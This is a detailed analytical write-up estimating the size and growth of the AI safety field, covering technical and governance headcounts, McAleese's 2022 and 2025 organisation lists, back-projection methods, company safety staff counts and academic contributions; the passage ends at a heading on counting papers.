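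Todd added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned more recent estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, but that these were still unpublished. Neither of the organisation's current articles cites them when discussing the size of the field. The figure of "a few thousand" may be based on them. If so, there may be a method, and perhaps a split by type of risk, that outsiders can't yet examine.

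The current figure isn't split, so it doesn't show whether technical or governance work is larger. If the total is 3,000 and Hilton's share of three-quarters still holds, there are 2,250 technical workers and 750 others. The proportions in McAleese's 2025 count would instead give about 1,640 technical workers and 1,360 others. The fieldbuilding guide hints at where the next recruits will go, with an estimate from Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering the field, that fellowships will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 others. Some of the research fellows will study governance, and under Hilton's rules none of them would count until they had finished training and started direct work.

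## How many people does the 2025 count of organisations find?

The total of 1,100 that 80,000 Hours thinks is too low comes from Stephen McAleese's lists of technical and non-technical organisations, published in September 2025. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, he counts 604 FTEs (rounded to 600) at technical organisations that were still active and 500 at non-technical ones.

These are his corrected figures. Readers found mistakes in the first version, and McAleese changed both lists.

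| | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Technical organisations | 70 | 70 |
| Technical FTEs, including closed organisations | 645 | 629 |
| Technical FTEs at active organisations | 620 | 604 |
| Non-technical organisations | 45 | 49 |
| Non-technical FTEs | 489 | 500 |

The technical total fell because Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research hackathons, had been listed twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40. A reader noticed this and asked whether the larger number included hackathon volunteers. McAleese replied that it was a mistake and that he would remove the duplicate. The corrected list has one entry of 30 FTEs, which matches neither of the originals. This removed 20 FTEs, but the total fell by only 16 because the entries in the first version add up to 649, not the published 645. Without the duplicate, there are really 69 technical organisations, 66 of them active.

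The non-technical total rose because McAleese added four organisations. Together they have 11 FTEs, assuming he didn't change the other entries. His published table still lists only the original 45 organisations, so any breakdown based on it adds up to 489 FTEs.

The closed organisations account for 25 technical FTEs. They are the Future of Humanity Institute, an alignment group at New York University, and the technical side of MIRI. McAleese treats MIRI's technical research as having ended in 2024 and also lists MIRI on the non-technical side as an advocacy group with five people.

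### How McAleese found and sized the organisations

McAleese used his own web searches, Gemini Deep Research, and data on safety organisations from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. He included organisations that he judged to focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence or make a significant contribution to it, through research or through work such as governance and advocacy. "Significant" is open to interpretation, and one critic wanted him to publish his guidelines for deciding what counted as AI safety.

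To estimate the FTEs at each organisation, he looked at its team page, LinkedIn, what it had produced and who was associated with that work. He told a reader that the final number was "an intuitive guess based on this information". In 2022 he had given a range for each organisation and said how confident he was in it, but the 2025 tables have a single number for each.

Many of the numbers look like guesses. On the non-technical list, 29 of the 45 entries are multiples of five, and they account for 380 of the 489 FTEs. If McAleese had counted the relevant staff name by name, only about nine entries should have been multiples of five. A few of the technical entries, such as 31, 29 and 19, look more like actual counts.

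If each of these guesses were typically wrong by half, and the errors were unrelated, most of them would cancel, leaving a typical error of only about 50 FTEs in either total. Errors in the same direction are more serious because they don't cancel as the list grows. For example, if McAleese tends to credit broad institutes with too many relevant staff, every such institute he adds inflates the total further.

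### The technical list

| McAleese's category | Active organisations | FTEs | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 190 | Google DeepMind 30, Apart Research 30, MATS 20, Stanford Center for AI Safety 20 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | Anthropic 40, Goodfire 29, Transluce 15 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | UK AI Security Institute 50, METR 31, Apollo Research 19 |
| Safety of large language models | 14 | 82 | OpenAI 15 |
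| Thirteen smaller categories | 24 | 110 | David Krueger's group 15 |
| Total | 66 | 604 | |

METR is a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. The six largest entries, from the UK institute down to Goodfire, make up 210 of the 604 FTEs. Of the 66 organisations, 38 have five FTEs or fewer, 128 in total. Missing a handful of these small organisations would hardly change the count, but a bad guess about the UK institute or Anthropic could easily shift it by 20 or 30 FTEs.

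Miscellaneous research, language model safety and interpretability are the top three categories by number of organisations. McAleese says they are also the top three by FTEs, but in his table, evaluations has considerably more FTEs than language model safety.

The categories are only a rough guide to what people work on, because the count puts each organisation in just one. For instance, it lists all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) names 13 safety teams at the company. One works on interpretability, and others work on alignment evaluations and on controlling models that may be working against their users.

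Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together have 90 FTEs, only about 15 per cent of the total. University groups have around 130, counting five for a student team at Harvard. So McAleese looked beyond organisations with "AI safety" in their names, although he found only those academics whose groups already had some reputation for safety research.

He also counted organisations that mainly help other people do research. MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety account for 48 technical FTEs. Hilton's rules for 80,000 Hours would exclude the trainees at these organisations and classify most programme staff as support. But some people there do research full-time, so removing all 48 would be wrong. This difference in rules is one reason 604 isn't strictly comparable with Hilton's 300.

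### The non-technical list

| McAleese's category | Organisations | FTEs | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 | European AI Office 50, Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) 40, UK AI Security Institute 25 |
| Research | 17 | 161 | Leverhulme Centre 25, CSET 20, AI Objectives Institute 16 |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 | Pause AI 20, The Future Society 18 |
| Forecasting | 1 | 20 | Epoch AI 20 |
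| Whistleblower support and company watchdog | 2 | 6 | The AI Whistleblower Initiative 5 |
| Total | 45 | 489 | |

The 223 FTEs in the governance category leave out some people who do AI governance work, because the list puts some of their organisations under research. CSET, which studies technology policy, is under research, while GovAI, which also does research, is under governance. Adding the two categories gives 384 FTEs, a better estimate of governance work on this list. That total still includes some people who do other things. Open Philanthropy, for example, has 15 FTEs in the research category, but it is mainly a funder, and most definitions of direct work count grantmaking as support.

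This list is also more concentrated than the technical one. The seven largest organisations have 200 of the 489 FTEs. The largest, the European AI Office, which oversees the most capable AI models under European Union law, accounts for a tenth of the total. McAleese's guess about how many of its officials work on catastrophic risks therefore affects the total more than his entries for the 14 smallest organisations combined.

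Five active organisations are on both lists: the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety. Together they have 105 technical and 70 non-technical FTEs. The UK institute's staff are divided roughly by the kind of work they do. Epoch AI's division is harder to defend, because McAleese labels all of its work forecasting but puts 5 FTEs on the technical list and 20 on the non-technical list.

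### Entries that readers thought were wrong

McAleese's 2025 count gives 10 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, compared with 25 in 2022. The academic who objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations worked at the centre, and he called the 10 a major undercount. He estimated 18 technical FTEs, after allowing for people on the centre's website who don't work on safety. The centre may have changed size in three years, but it seems likelier that McAleese treated graduate students and interns differently in the two counts.

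Another reader was surprised by the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese replied that he had looked at the companies' research agendas and publications and counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He knew of only a few such teams at each company and said he might be underestimating, given how fast both had grown. He also acknowledged that this approach leaves out the many employees who work on safety some of the time, who could add up to a large number of FTEs. Someone else thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with his estimate of 30.

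The best-informed objection on the non-technical side was instead that a figure was too high. The Leverhulme Centre respondent thought only about six of the centre's 25 FTEs were relevant. McAleese had already cut the centre from 10 people to 4 in 2022, so it is strange that his next count lists 25. He may have started again from the centre's staff page without checking his old corrections. He told the respondent that he could lower the figure, but the corrected version of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* still has 25. The respondent also said that the figure for the Ada Lovelace Institute, another broad organisation, listed with 15 FTEs, was probably too high.

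Taken at face value, the specific corrections would add 8 technical FTEs at Berkeley and at least 10 at DeepMind, and remove about 19 non-technical FTEs at Leverhulme. The totals would then be about 620 technical and 480 non-technical FTEs. The change is small, and three entries are too few to judge all 111 by, but each suggests that the count either understates technical staff or overstates non-technical staff. A plausible reason is that outsiders tend to miss technical people at companies and universities, where much of the relevant work happens inside teams with other names, while at policy institutes they see the whole staff page and have to guess how many people to include.

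The Leverhulme respondent also asked why McAleese had included DeepMind but not other leading AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The complaint is wrong about OpenAI, which is on both lists, but fair for Anthropic, which has no non-technical entry, and xAI, which is on neither list. Arb Research describes xAI's safety teams as nominally focused on misuse, so they might qualify under McAleese's broad view of the risks. McAleese agreed to add more companies to the non-technical list. If Anthropic had 10 governance staff, the figure he gives for each of OpenAI and DeepMind, the total would rise by about 2 per cent.

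### People missing from both lists

The 2025 count includes almost no individual researchers. The 2022 technical list had an "Other" row of 80 people. The 2025 list has no such row and lists only two people individually, Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy. Some of the 80 presumably joined organisations now on the list, but probably not all of them did, and new people have probably replaced some of those who did. When the Berkeley academic complained that the count missed researchers outside branded organisations, McAleese said he might add an "other" category. A row as large as the 2022 one would bring the technical total to about 680.

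Chinese researchers are almost as scarce in the count. The same critic pointed out that the technical list omitted many Chinese groups, including at least one in Beijing with "AI safety" in its name. The list's only clearly Chinese entry is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The non-technical list has 15 FTEs at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the China AI Safety and Development Association. Arb Research has a low opinion of safety work at China's AI companies but thinks that safety research at Chinese universities is growing. A count based mainly on searches in English would probably miss much of that research.

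Two readers thought the gaps were even larger. One believed there were dozens of unlisted organisations doing at least some safety work and named several. McAleese hadn't heard of them and said he would work on including them. The other pointed to a "gigantic" social science literature on AI governance. Most of its authors work in ordinary university departments, which an organisation count isn't designed to find, so the non-technical list must leave people out as well as include too many, and it isn't known whether the two errors balance.

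One commenter tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. His 2022 post implied that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2025 post implied more than 100 for the same year. McAleese seemed to keep discovering people who had already been working for years. The commenter reasoned that if this pattern continued, the true number for 2025 might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than McAleese's figure, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

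McAleese agreed that his longer list was one possible reason for the change. But he had also started to assume that each organisation had its current number of staff from the year it was founded, which raises the early figures even if he found no one new. The revisions therefore exaggerate how many people he had missed. An undercount of half is still possible, given the missing independents, the Chinese groups and the part-time safety work at companies, but it needs better evidence than these revisions.

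### Is 1,100 a small number?

Readers also argued about what to compare the total with. One cited official statistics that put British employment in green jobs at 690,900 FTEs in 2023, to show how small the AI safety figures were. Another liked the idea but objected that most green jobs, such as installing heat pumps, aren't research jobs, and said a fairer comparison would be with climate scientists and energy engineers.

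McAleese preferred to compare the field with large technical projects. He put the number of researchers at roughly 2,000 for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 3,000 for the Human Genome Project and 3,000 on site at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. One reader accepted that a few thousand might be enough but thought it much worse to have too few people than too many.

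The project figures came from ChatGPT with web search, so they are no more reliable than the headcounts. People on those projects also worked towards an agreed goal under some common direction, whereas the 604 technical FTEs are spread across 66 organisations, most of them tiny, that disagree about what the problem is. If McAleese's comparison is appropriate, the technical side would still have to become several times larger to reach the size he had in mind.

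### Has anyone counted since?

As of October 2026, McAleese's lists appear to be the latest organisation count with both a technical and a non-technical total. He compiled them in September 2025, so the figures are a year old and slightly incomplete for 2025, because they leave out organisations founded later that year.

The closest thing to a newer count is Arb Research's third annual review, which covers the year to the end of November 2025. Arb, a research consultancy, organised the review by research agenda, meaning a body of work with similar methods or aims. Its team spent about two hours on each of roughly 70 agendas and gave rough FTE ranges for some of them. They estimated 10 to 50 for unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and more than 500 "in some sense" for "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models to bring their output closer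 to what the developers want.

That last figure is almost as large as McAleese's whole technical list, but the two almost certainly don't cover the same people. Arb's figure refers to the teams at most AI companies that refine a model after its initial training, while McAleese lists only 15 technical FTEs at OpenAI. Much of this refinement also improves the product, and Hilton would probably have excluded most of the engineers who do it. Including them could roughly double the technical total without adding any organisations.

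Adding up Arb's ranges wouldn't give a total either. According to its *Methodology*, the same people and work can belong to several agendas, so a sum would count some researchers two or three times. The review also leaves out policy, strategy, misuse and general tests of what models can do. It therefore has no governance figure to compare with the technical ones, and it excludes some of the evaluation work that makes up a sixth of McAleese's technical list.

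## How fast has each side grown since 2022?

According to McAleese's two published counts, technical safety grew by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025, and non-technical safety by about 71%. His 2025 lists also give each organisation's founding year. Estimating the field's 2022 size from those years gives very different growth rates, and which side grew faster depends on what is assumed about past staff numbers.

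| Method | Technical FTEs, 2022 to 2025 | Growth a year | Non-technical FTEs, 2022 to 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals, rounded | 300 to 600 | 26% | 100 to 500 | 71% |
| McAleese's rates for 2010–2025 | | 21% | | About 30% |
| 2025 lists, with staff constant since founding | 386 to 604 | 16% | 294 to 489 | 18% |
| 2025 lists, with staff rising in a straight line from one | 158 to 604 | 56% | 158 to 489 | 46% |

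Except in the second row, these are compound rates over three years. For example, 300 × 1.26³ is about 600.

### Comparing the published totals

The first method is the simplest, but it is sensitive to rounding. McAleese's tables for 2022 add up to 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers. Starting from those totals, the technical side grew 30% a year and the non-technical side 80%. If the non-technical total was instead about 55, as the commenter Mauricio thought, that side grew 109% a year. Taking the same 31 people off the technical total would raise its rate only from 30% to 35%. The non-technical rate is therefore much less certain, because its starting number was so small.

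The non-technical total still rises from 78 to 384, or about 70% a year, without the organisations that McAleese labels advocacy, forecasting, whistleblower support or watchdog in 2025. This is the closest his lists come to a growth rate for AI governance work alone.

A bigger problem is that he searched more widely in 2025 than in 2022, so some of the increase comes from finding organisations he had missed.

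### The fitted curves

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* also reports growth rates for the whole period from 2010 to 2025. McAleese fitted exponential curves to the technical data, which gave 24% a year for organisations and 21% for FTEs. He gives about 30% a year for both on the non-technical side.

None of these growth rates is specific to the period since 2022. McAleese describes technical growth as slow for a decade and much faster after 2020, and the technical curve averages the two periods. He says non-technical growth accelerated around 2023, but that a straight line fits the whole period well.

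On a straight line, the percentage growth rate falls each year because the same number of people is added to a growing total. A line from 10 FTEs in 2010 to 500 in 2025 adds about 33 a year. The field would more than quadruple in the first year and grow by only 7% in the last.

McAleese doesn't explain how he got 30% from a line, but he probably used its two ends. The only non-technical entry founded by 2010 is DeepMind, with 10 FTEs. Growth from 10 FTEs to 500 over 15 years is 30% a year, and so is growth from one organisation to 49. If he did use the two ends, the FTE rate depends on DeepMind having had ten governance staff in the year it was founded, which is hard to believe. Starting from one person instead would give 51% a year.

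One reader compared the 21% with growth in AI capabilities research, which aims to make systems more powerful. He guessed that capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year, citing OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 and a doubling of machine learning papers roughly every two years. Capabilities research may well be growing faster than safety research, but this comparison doesn't establish that, because OpenAI's figures are actual staff numbers from two dates, whereas McAleese derived his rate from founding years and a single estimate of each organisation's size.

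The same reader thought governance was growing even more slowly than technical safety, including in the last three years. The data behind the graphs show that the technical side has added more FTEs since 2022 (218, compared with 195 on the non-technical side), but the non-technical side grew slightly faster in percentage terms.

### Rebuilding 2022 from the 2025 lists

Those increases are based on estimated 2022 headcounts, calculated by assuming that every organisation founded by 2022 already had as many staff as in 2025. Organisations that closed in 2024 are included in the 2022 figure but not in the 2025 figure.

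On the technical list, the 39 entries that date from 2022 or earlier have 386 FTEs. The 2025 total for active organisations is 604, which gives a growth rate of 16% a year. The first version's entries would give 406 FTEs in 2022 and 624 in 2025, or 15% a year. The bottom row of McAleese's published table still has the uncorrected total of 645, although the entries above it add up to 629.

On the non-technical list, the 25 organisations that date from 2022 or earlier have 294 of the 489 itemised FTEs, which implies growth of 18% a year. McAleese published no founding years for the four organisations he added later. If all four were founded after 2022, the rate rises to 19%. Without the 50 FTEs he guessed for the European AI Office, non-technical growth would be 14% a year.

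Under this method, the total can change only when an organisation opens or closes. The method counts 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic in 2021, when the company was founded, and in every later year. It therefore measures the number of organisations founded, weighted by their present size.

This also helps explain why the technical curves in McAleese's graphs seem to level off in 2025. When one reader said they looked S-shaped, McAleese replied that it was only September, so he hadn't included organisations founded later in the year. That is true, but the curves would have flattened even if every existing organisation had been hiring quickly. The five technical organisations founded in 2025 added 24 FTEs, and the three closures in 2024 removed 25.

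### Why the answers differ

The organisations on the 2025 lists fall into three groups, according to whether McAleese had counted them in 2022.

| FTEs in 2025 | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations named on his 2022 lists | 223 | 166 |
| Organisations that existed in 2022 but weren't on those lists | 143 | 128 |
| Organisations founded since | 238 | 195 |
| Total | 604 | 489 |

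Comparing the published totals counts everyone in the second row as growth. On the non-technical side, this row includes The Future Society, with 18 FTEs, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 each. All three were founded by 2018, so these 48 FTEs can't all have been added since 2022, and the 71% is too high.

The 2022 technical count also leaves out some organisations, which makes the starting point too low. The 80 people in its "Other" row partly offset this, because the 2025 list has no such row.

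Back-projection avoids these changes in coverage because both figures come from the same list, but it overstates past headcounts because it holds each organisation's staff constant. The 17 active technical organisations on both of McAleese's lists grew from 167 researchers in 2022 to 223 in 2025, or 10% a year. The 12 non-technical ones grew from 76 to 166, or 30% a year. Back-projection would put both growth rates at zero.

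Some of the change at these organisations probably comes from how McAleese counted, most obviously at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Leverhulme Centre, whose staff disputed his 2025 figures. Without these two, the growth rates are 14% for technical organisations and 25% for non-technical ones. The difference is still substantial, but it is now based on 16 and 11 organisations respectively.

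A better estimate would use McAleese's 2022 figures where they exist and back-project only the organisations he missed. It should also leave out the two "Other" rows from 2022, since the 2025 figures have no equivalent rows.

| Size of the missed organisations in 2022 | Technical FTEs in 2022 | Growth a year | Non-technical FTEs in 2022 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2025 | 340 | 21% | 204 | 34% |
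| Half their 2025 size | 269 | 31% | 140 | 52% |

Technical safety has probably grown by roughly 20 to 30% a year, and the non-technical side by 35 to 50%. By these estimates, the non-technical side has still grown clearly faster, but by much less than the published totals suggest. The estimates depend on the guesses about individual organisations and don't cover researchers who work outside them.

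### GovAI's staff, calculated and recorded

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), with 40 FTEs and a founding year of 2018 on McAleese's list, is a good test of the two back-projections. If its staff were constant, it had 40 people in 2022. If it started with one person and grew by the same number each year, the answer is

1 + (40 − 1) × 4/7 ≈ 23,

because four of the seven years between 2018 and 2025 had passed by 2022.

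McAleese counted 10 people at GovAI in 2022. GovAI's *Annual Report 2020* describes a core team of 9 researchers, plus 21 affiliates and collaborators, and its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) lists 25 people as of May 2024.

| Year | Recorded size | If constant | If a straight line from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9 core researchers | 40 | 12 |
| 2022 | 10, by McAleese's count | 40 | 23 |
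| 2024 | 25 people in May | 40 | 34 |

Both methods overstate the headcount for every earlier year, the constant one by a lot. The straight line is too high because GovAI seems to have grown slowly at first and then quickly. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), it grew from about 20 staff at the start of 2024 to 30 full-time staff at the end, and expected six more people to join in early 2025.

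GovAI's founding year is also debatable. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* says it was founded in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in June 2021, but GovAI traces its work back to 2016. Assuming linear growth from 2016 gives an estimate of 27 people in 2022, while assuming it from 2021 gives 11, almost exactly what McAleese found at the time.

Another reason to doubt the increase from 10 to 40 is that the two figures may count different groups. McAleese's figure for 2022 looks like a count of researchers, while 40 is close to what one would expect for GovAI's whole staff in 2025, including operations. GovAI's staff list for May 2024 had 25 people, of whom 17 were core researchers or research scholars and eight were non-research staff. If about a third of the 40 were also in non-research roles, there were about 27 researchers, and the growth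 rate since 2022 falls from 59% a year to 39%. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives an even smaller number for the research team, which grew from 11 to 17 in 2025, though this may leave out the year-long visitors.

### Does a straight line work better?

McAleese suggested that assuming each organisation starts with one FTE and adds staff linearly might be more realistic. He added that this would be inaccurate for organisations that grow rapidly and then level off.

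Applying his suggestion to both lists gives about 158 FTEs on each side in 2022, with growth of 56% a year on the technical side and 46% on the non-technical side. Technical growth is faster here because so many of the technical organisations were young. The 2025 list has 14 technical entries with a founding year of 2022, and the straight line gives each of them one person that year. But McAleese's first list counted 10 people at each of three of them, the Center for AI Safety, the Fund for Alignment Research and Conjecture. So for the technical side the line is badly wrong in the other direction, making the 2022 headcount much too low and the 56% growth rate too high.

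A straight line fits the growth of the UK AI Security Institute, which had a different name in 2024. In February of that year, Hogarth (2024) wrote in *Third progress report* that it had hired 23 technical researchers and aimed for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By 20 May, it had more than 30. A straight line from one person in 2023 to McAleese's 50 in 2025 gives about 25 in 2024, whereas the constant method gives 50 from the start. That overcount doesn't affect the comparison with 2022, when the institute didn't exist, but it exaggerates the 2023 jump on McAleese's graph.

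Among other technical organisations, Anthropic grew from 15 to 40 between his two lists and DeepMind from 20 to 30, while Conjecture stayed at 10 and Redwood Research fell from 12 to 10. One outsider compiled both lists, so small changes such as Redwood's may not be real.

Some policy organisations have grown fast. LawAI, a research institute that works on law and AI, grew from 20 to 28 staff during 2025 and planned to grow by another 50% in 2026, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). GovAI grew by about half in 2024. These two rates are probably well above average, because growing organisations have more reason to publicise their staff numbers. LawAI isn't on McAleese's list, so its hiring doesn't affect any of the rates based on that list.

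### The figures for 2015 and 2016

Readers noticed that back-projection gave headcounts that were too high for earlier years. One reader who was in the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were then doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI, while McAleese's graph showed about 50. McAleese agreed that this was too high and blamed the assumption that staff numbers had stayed constant, which gave DeepMind 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards.

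The DeepMind figure accounts for most of the disagreement. The 2025 list gives 56 FTEs for 2015, of which 30 are at DeepMind. Assuming linear growth there from one person in 2010 would give 11 people in 2015 and reduce the total to 37, close to the reader's guess.

The suggestion that McAleese was undercounting today's field by 50 to 100% rested on his upward revision of the 2016 figure. His tables show that almost all of that revision comes from the constant-staff assumption. The old growth model gives about 25 researchers in 2016 and the new list gives 108, but 99 of those 108 are at groups that were already in the old model, such as DeepMind, OpenAI and David Krueger's group. Only nine are at additions (GoodAI, Truthful AI and Roman Yampolskiy). The revision is therefore very weak evidence that McAleese is missing people today, although his omissions from the 2022 lists show that he can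 overlook large organisations.

Some founding years are also unreliable. In 2022, McAleese described the dates for three academic groups, including Krueger's, as rough guesses, and said the model was fairly robust to them. That was reasonable when the model assumed a group started from zero and grew slowly, but if it assumes constant staff, a wrong date puts the group's full headcount in the wrong year. In one small case, the 2025 list gives 2023 as the founding year of a Prague research group where McAleese had already counted two people in 2022.

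### Google Scholar profiles and fellowships

The number of Google Scholar profiles with the tag "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, or about 88% a year. The profile count is McAleese's only indicator that doesn't depend on founding dates or staff pages. It grew faster than any plausible estimate of non-technical FTE growth, as one would expect, since adding a tag takes so little effort.

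The indicator can't show whether governance grew faster than technical safety, because McAleese reported no equivalent count for a technical tag. It may also miss departures, since people who leave the field have little reason to update their profiles.

In 2022, McAleese checked how many of these people worked outside the organisations on his list and found only about eight of the 45. He didn't repeat the check for the 300, so we can't tell from the total whether most of them also work at listed organisations, in which case the tag mainly confirms growth he had already counted, or whether the organisation count misses a large group of academics.

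Fellowships are another sign of interest in governance. GovAI's three-month programme grew by an average of 83% a year, from 12 fellows in 2022 to 24 in 2023, 36 in 2024 and 74 in 2025. Because each fellow stays for a quarter of the year, the 74 amount to only about 18 FTEs, and Hilton's rules would exclude them as trainees. Applications have grown much faster than places. GovAI received 670 in 2023 and 9,700 in 2024, and applications for LawAI's seasonal fellowship rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025. These roughly tenfold increases overstate the growth of governance, since over the same periods GovAI took on only 12 more fellows and LawAI eight more staff.

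## How many technical safety researchers in companies and universities are missed?

Adding researchers in ordinary university departments and less visible company teams to McAleese's 604 technical FTEs brings the total to perhaps 750 to 1,900. The upper end is less certain than the lower because it depends on guesses about how much academic AI research is relevant to catastrophic risks.

### Safety staff at the AI companies

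The AI companies declined to provide staff numbers for Olson's March 2026 column (also published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*), so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to investigate. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up about 3 per cent of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

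| Company | McAleese's technical FTEs, September 2025 | Glass.ai's safety staff, March 2026 | The company's view of Glass.ai's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 119 | Too low |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | No separate figure | Too low |
| OpenAI | 15 | No separate figure | Too low |
| xAI | Not on the list | No separate figure | No reply |
| These four together | 85 | 373 | |
| Meta | 5 | Not covered | |

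OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI therefore have 254 of the 373, compared with 45 on McAleese's list. The two counts are only six months apart, so hiring can't explain much of a fourfold difference. Most of it must come from differences in who was counted.

McAleese looked for teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Glass.ai also counted people who keep AI tools secure or try to stop them from sending users into psychosis, work usually classed as security or trust and safety. It included bug bounty participants (people who report flaws for payment) and safety fellows on temporary contracts. Few bug bounty participants can be working full-time on safety at one company, and Hilton would have excluded many of the fellows as trainees. The column's description doesn't limit the count to technical work, so some of the 373 may be policy staff.

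The companies, by contrast, all suggested that the counts were too low. Anthropic told Olson that safety was part of all its key teams, and that 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI as their day job. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and DeepMind described an "extensive team" across the company. None would give a figure, and they all have an interest in looking careful, so these replies are weak evidence. Still, Anthropic's explanation could well be true, because a counter who looks for safety teams by name will miss safety work done elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, dissolved its Superalignment team within a year of announcing it in 2023, and anyone who continued the same work in another group would have become harder to find.

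Counts based on online profiles can also be badly wrong. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) used LinkedIn to estimate how many machine learning researchers worked at IT consultancies, then checked the method on well-known AI companies. Their estimate for Anthropic was 9 researchers among 2,000 employees, which they called implausibly low. They had no assessments of individual CVs for Anthropic, so they relied on keywords and on assumptions suited to consultancies, where such researchers are rare.

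It is just as easy to count people who don't work on safety. Schons and colleagues tested classifiers on CVs that human reviewers had rated, and their best one found 79 per cent of the real researchers and wrongly accepted about 7 per cent of everyone else. If an equally accurate safety classifier went through 2,000 employees, of whom 100 worked on safety, it would find 79 of them and add about 140 people who did something else. Glass.ai's error rates may be better or worse, but safety staff are a small minority at these companies, so a few false positives per hundred employees would inflate its count.

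Any figure for Anthropic also dates quickly. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and $6.6 million per employee over the last 12 months. That implies at least 5,000 employees, up from the 2,000 used in the check on the LinkedIn method. McAleese's 40 FTEs were 2 per cent of 2,000, and the same share of 5,000 would be 100. But most of the new employees may be salespeople and product engineers.

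If between half and all of the 373 people Glass.ai counted do technical safety work, McAleese's total for the four companies is too low by roughly 100 to 290. The gap could be larger if the companies are right.

### Multiplying academics by a share of their work

Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) tries to estimate how much academics contribute to AI safety without thinking of themselves as safety researchers. Leech's favourite example is research on transparency, which aims to show what a trained model has learned and what it is trying to do. Academics study it for many reasons, but it was a core part of 6 of the 11 proposals for aligning very advanced AI in a summary he cites.

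He starts with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then multiplies by the share of their work that is relevant to safety:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that makes current systems safer. CS is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with the safety of current systems. SL is the fraction of research on current safety that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI. The first term covers capabilities research that helps with long-term safety, and the second covers safety research on current systems that also helps with long-term safety.

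Leech says that none of these values is obvious. For illustration, suppose that C is 90 per cent, S is 2 per cent, CS is 5 per cent and SL is 10 per cent. Then

SR = (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.0065,

or 0.65 per cent, which gives about 550 to 670 FTEs. If CS is 10 per cent instead of 5, the result rises to between 920 and 1,130.

The next table applies a range of shares to his field size.

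| Relevant share of academic AI work | FTEs | After Leech's 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 84–103 | 17–21 |
| 0.5% | 420–515 | 84–103 |
| 1% | 840–1,030 | 168–206 |
| 2% | 1,680–2,060 | 336–412 |
| 5% | 4,200–5,150 | 840–1,030 |

The discount reflects his assumption, made for the sake of argument, that an hour of this academic work is worth a fifth as much as an hour of work aimed directly at very advanced AI. The discount makes sense for comparing contributions but not for a headcount, because a researcher who accomplishes little still holds a full-time job.

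In other ways his model is conservative, because it leaves out all of industry, every discipline except computer science, and the best-known academic safety centres, which he counts with the effective altruism movement. He estimated from the number of papers that commercial AI research was about a tenth as large as academic research.

One commenter gave about a 30 per cent chance that Leech was roughly right about how much academics contributed. The commenter thought alignment probably needed people's full attention, so researchers with other aims would rarely help with its core problems. The same commenter guessed that the movement's own researchers did about 70 per cent of the work by value. Another pointed out that the same reasoning works for almost any cause. Plenty of academics study animals, and some of their findings are relevant to animal welfare, but it would be odd to conclude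 that animal welfare isn't neglected.

The animal comparison is the stronger objection to using Leech's method for a headcount. A zoologist who studies pain in fish may do more for fish than many campaigners, yet nobody would list her as an animal welfare worker unless that was her aim. If an AI safety headcount follows the same rule, most of Leech's academics don't count. Krueger, who saw little technical difference between the two kinds of work, would presumably count more of them. The method gives FTEs of relevant work, which may be spread over many thousands of people who don't think of themselves as working on AI safety.

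There is also some overlap between academic estimates and McAleese's 2025 list. Leech mentions the Stanford Center for AI Safety as an example of academics doing relevant work without ever mentioning very advanced AI or alignment, but McAleese's list already includes that centre, with 20 FTEs. Adding an academic estimate to the list's total of 604 therefore requires first subtracting the 130 or so university FTEs already on it.

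### Counting papers

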